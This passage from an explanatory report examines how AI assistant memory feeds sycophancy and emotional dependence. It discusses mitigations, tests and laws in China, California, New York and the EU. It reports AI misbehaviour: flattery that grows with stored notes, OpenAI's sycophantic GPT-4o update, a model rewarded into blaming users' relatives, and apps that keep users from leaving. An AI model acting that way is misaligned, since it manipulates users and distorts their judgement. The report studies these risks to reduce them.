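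The paper supports this idea with an argument and an analogy to psychiatric drugs but no experiment, so the effects are hypotheses. The trials described earlier support them only in part. Friendliness increased attachment up to a point, but memory didn't make the chatbot in the same trial more engaging or helpful, and warmth alone made the Harborview assistant less persuasive. The paper also discusses who should control the settings, because settings that might support a patient in treatment could also help an extremist group recruit.

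### Limiting what the assistant remembers

Developers could ask users before storing anything. In the donated records from the older version of ChatGPT, users had requested very few of the memories. Claude partly does this by leaving out topics such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Asking about every item would probably tire people. In the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people spotted leaks somewhat more often when the agent asked only about sensitive items than when they had to approve everything.

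A system could also restrict a memory to the purpose for which the user shared it. OpenAI describes a project-only memory for healthcare and other regulated workspaces, in which chats can draw only on other chats in the same project. If Denise had a separate project for the bakery, the assistant's replies about payroll would no longer take account of hospital visiting hours. This works only if she keeps the subjects apart, and she might well mention her brother while doing the payroll.

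Memories could also expire. OpenAI's listed controls don't include an expiry date, but the invented four-variable ring shows what one might do. In the weaker ring, with link strengths of 0.1, a weekly push on personalisation eventually raises trust by 2.67 points. If personalisation kept 50% of its value each week instead of 80%, trust would rise by only 1.03 points. In the stronger ring, with link strengths of 0.3, the same change would cut the loop gain from about 5 to 2, which is still enough for growth. Even if personalisation kept nothing from week to week, the gain would be 1.01, because trust, reliance and influence would persist in Denise.

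A reset is difficult because ChatGPT can keep the same information in several places. Its "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove what she said about her brother, Denise may have to look through her saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. If she turns memory off but keeps her old chats, ChatGPT may build new memories from them when she turns it on again.

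For a single conversation, she can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized". ChatGPT then uses no existing memories or custom instructions, and the chat adds nothing to memory unless she saves it. She must choose this option before the chat starts. OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

If an assistant showed which memories shaped an answer, users could judge whether it had used them sensibly. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quotes release notes from January 2026 in which OpenAI said that any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source. ChatGPT users can mark some sources as irrelevant, and correct or delete others. But the list of sources may be incomplete, and memory can affect an answer indirectly by changing the assistant's web search terms.

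OpenAI's published figures measure how well ChatGPT's memory works, but not whether these controls work. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by the company's own measurements, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. These gains probably make ChatGPT more useful. They also mean it personalises more effectively, but none of the figures measures whether it agrees more with users who are wrong.

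### Keeping facts apart from opinions

A developer could label each memory as a fact, a preference or an opinion. When a user asked for a judgement, the model would form its answer without the stored opinions, then use the user's preferences to decide how to express it. For example, suppose Denise has told her assistant that her father is in hospital and that her brother is selfish. The assistant needs the fact about her father to plan her week, but her view of her brother is an opinion, and the assistant shouldn't treat it as evidence if she asks whether she is being unfair to him.

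Nobody seems to have tested this exact design. In the nearest evidence, Bensal and colleagues found that sycophancy dropped when they replaced extracted notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation. This suggests a memory should at least include any correction the assistant gave.

Withholding opinions has a drawback, because sometimes the user is right and the model is wrong. The categories also overlap. "My brother hasn't visited for two weeks" looks like a fact, but he may have come on afternoons when Denise was at work, without her knowing.

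### Rewarding advice that users still value later

Training on immediate approval can reward influence as well as help. A developer could reduce this risk by asking users again after they had seen the results, and combining the two ratings:

score = (1 − w) × immediate approval + w × later approval,

where w is the weight on the later answer. In the earlier invented example, 80% of users liked being told that a relative was to blame and 70% liked a balanced reply. Training on those ratings led the model to blame the relative 88% of the time. Now suppose that a month later, 50% of the first group and 65% of the second say the advice served them well. With w at 0.4 the two replies score the same, and the model keeps giving them equally often. With w at 0.5 it blames the relative only 38% of the time.

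Later ratings can also mislead. Users who regret taking the advice may have stopped using the assistant, so the developer would hear mainly from the satisfied ones. A later rating is also more useful only if the user has found out how things went. If Denise still wrongly believes a month later that her brother stayed away out of spite, she will give the advice a second good rating.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues showed that asking whether the advice made people feel better is not a safe measure either. Flattery would less easily improve the answers to questions about specific outcomes, such as whether Denise and her brother are speaking again, but asking such questions would require the company to know more about her family.

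### Tests before and after release

A test with an empty memory can miss the kind of sycophancy that Bensal and colleagues found, which appeared only once the model had notes about the user. A better test would gradually add months of realistic conversations to the memory, some containing mistaken opinions, and repeat the same questions along the way. It would also show whether agreement kept rising or jumped only once, which matters for identifying a feedback loop.

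According to OpenAI, its flattering GPT-4o update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It has since committed to adding one. Developers could also check for sycophancy earlier, using the best-of-N test that Sharma and colleagues ran at Anthropic, which shows what a preference model would encourage before anyone trains an assistant on it.

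Models need a separate test for emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, an automated grader rated an updated GPT-5 as meeting the company's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. These figures are self-reported, and the test scores measure the model's responses, not whether users became less dependent on it.

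Only a test that continues after release can show whether there is a feedback loop between trust and use. A company could keep a random group of users without personalisation for a year and compare their trust and use with everyone else's. To isolate the loop, it would also have to compare users for whom the system's memory keeps growing with users for whom it is frozen. Detecting a weak loop would require very large groups, but together they would include about 100,000 people, only 0.1% of the users of a service with 100 million.

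### China's measures on emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, address both reliance and influence. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, providers must not cater to users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence and damage real relationships. Providers also must not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

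Under other articles, users can delete their past conversations, and a provider needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from those conversations. The provider must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a further warning when it detects signs of excessive dependence. The articles also prohibit keeping a conversation going to stop someone from leaving, which some companion apps do.

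The measures protect adults as well as children, but they cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services are exempt if they don't offer it. Denise's assistant would probably have been exempt while it wrote spreadsheet formulas. It is less clear whether it would still have been exempt in the third week, when she began to write about her father.

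The text doesn't define excessive dependence or require memory to be off by default. The measures themselves set fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is little for a large company, although regulators can also suspend a service. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, criticise China's approach for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and recommend considering people's mental condition too. The final measures have special provisions for minors and older people, but a 40-year-old who has just lost a parent may be more vulnerable than people in either group.

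### California and New York put limits on memory

The California Legislature's first law on the subject, *Companion chatbots* (2025), did little about the feedback loop. It required a plan for conversations about suicide and a notice that the chatbot wasn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. It also required break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors.

In September 2026 California replaced the provisions for minors with a much stricter law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the law and legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companion chatbots must by default keep no lasting memory of conversations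 with a child, with some special provisions from the age of 16. The defaults also limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults.

The memory setting stops reliance from feeding back into personalisation, while the time limits restrict reliance directly. Neither prevents a chatbot from flattering a child within the time allowed. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that operators must carry out annual risk assessments and undergo independent child safety audits, which might catch some of the problems that the default settings don't address.

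New York also began with a narrow law. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion partly by its use of retained information to personalise conversations. But it doesn't limit that use, and requires only regular notices that the companion isn't human and a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

A second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes further for people under 18. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, except some business and single-purpose tools. It bans flattery and sycophancy, which could raise trust, and unprompted questions about the user's emotions, which invite self-disclosure. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health or personal affairs from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect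 on 1 January 2027, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

This law covers more of the feedback loop than California's, but it may be hard to enforce because it doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. If a chatbot tells a pupil her essay is excellent, that could be flattery or an accurate assessment. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

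Neither state's memory restrictions are aimed at adults like Denise, but researchers could still use them to learn about adults by comparing users just below and just above the age at which the restrictions end. If 17-year-olds in New York trusted their assistants less than 18-year-olds did, and the gap hadn't existed before 2027, the law would be a likely cause. But the law changes memory, flattery and emotional questions together, so the comparison couldn't show which of these changes mattered.

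### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

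The conditions exclude most of what the loop would produce. An assistant that became agreeable because users liked agreement may not be using a purposefully manipulative technique. Many small shifts in Denise's view of her brother might never amount to significant harm in law. A regulator would also have to establish what she would have decided without the assistant, which nobody can observe in a single person.

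### What protection costs

Memory can make an assistant more helpful as well as more persuasive. Without it, Denise would have to explain the payroll every month. Someone with a brain injury who uses an assistant to keep track of appointments and medicines would lose much more.

A rule as broad as New York's 12-hour limit can remove useful and even protective information. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to nuts, it apparently can't use that fact when she asks for a recipe on Tuesday. A pupil with dyslexia would have to ask for suitable explanations in every session. In Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026), the industry group Tech:NYC objects that children's safety "should not mean cutting them off" from tools for learning and careers. The group represents companies that the law restricts, but the allergy example suggests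 that legislators should at least exempt facts a user has asked the system to keep.

Restrictions on adults also raise the objection of paternalism. Denise may know that the assistant flatters her and prefer it that way after a day at the hospital. A default that she can change respects that choice better than a ban, though it gives less protection to people who change it without much thought. Rules for children can restrict adults too. According to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, New York's limits apply to anyone a company hasn't yet confirmed is an adult. An adult who doesn't want to prove her age would therefore lose the assistant's memory of her personal life.

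Age checks are also a form of monitoring, although New York requires companies to delete the information afterwards. China goes further, requiring providers to collect an emergency or guardian contact, look for signs of extreme distress and dependence, and alert the contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. Such an alert could save someone. But to notice that Denise is becoming dependent, a company has to compare her current use of the assistant with her past use, so it must keep the kind of record that other measures would delete. For simple warnings, her own phone could count how often she opens the assistant and show the total only to her.
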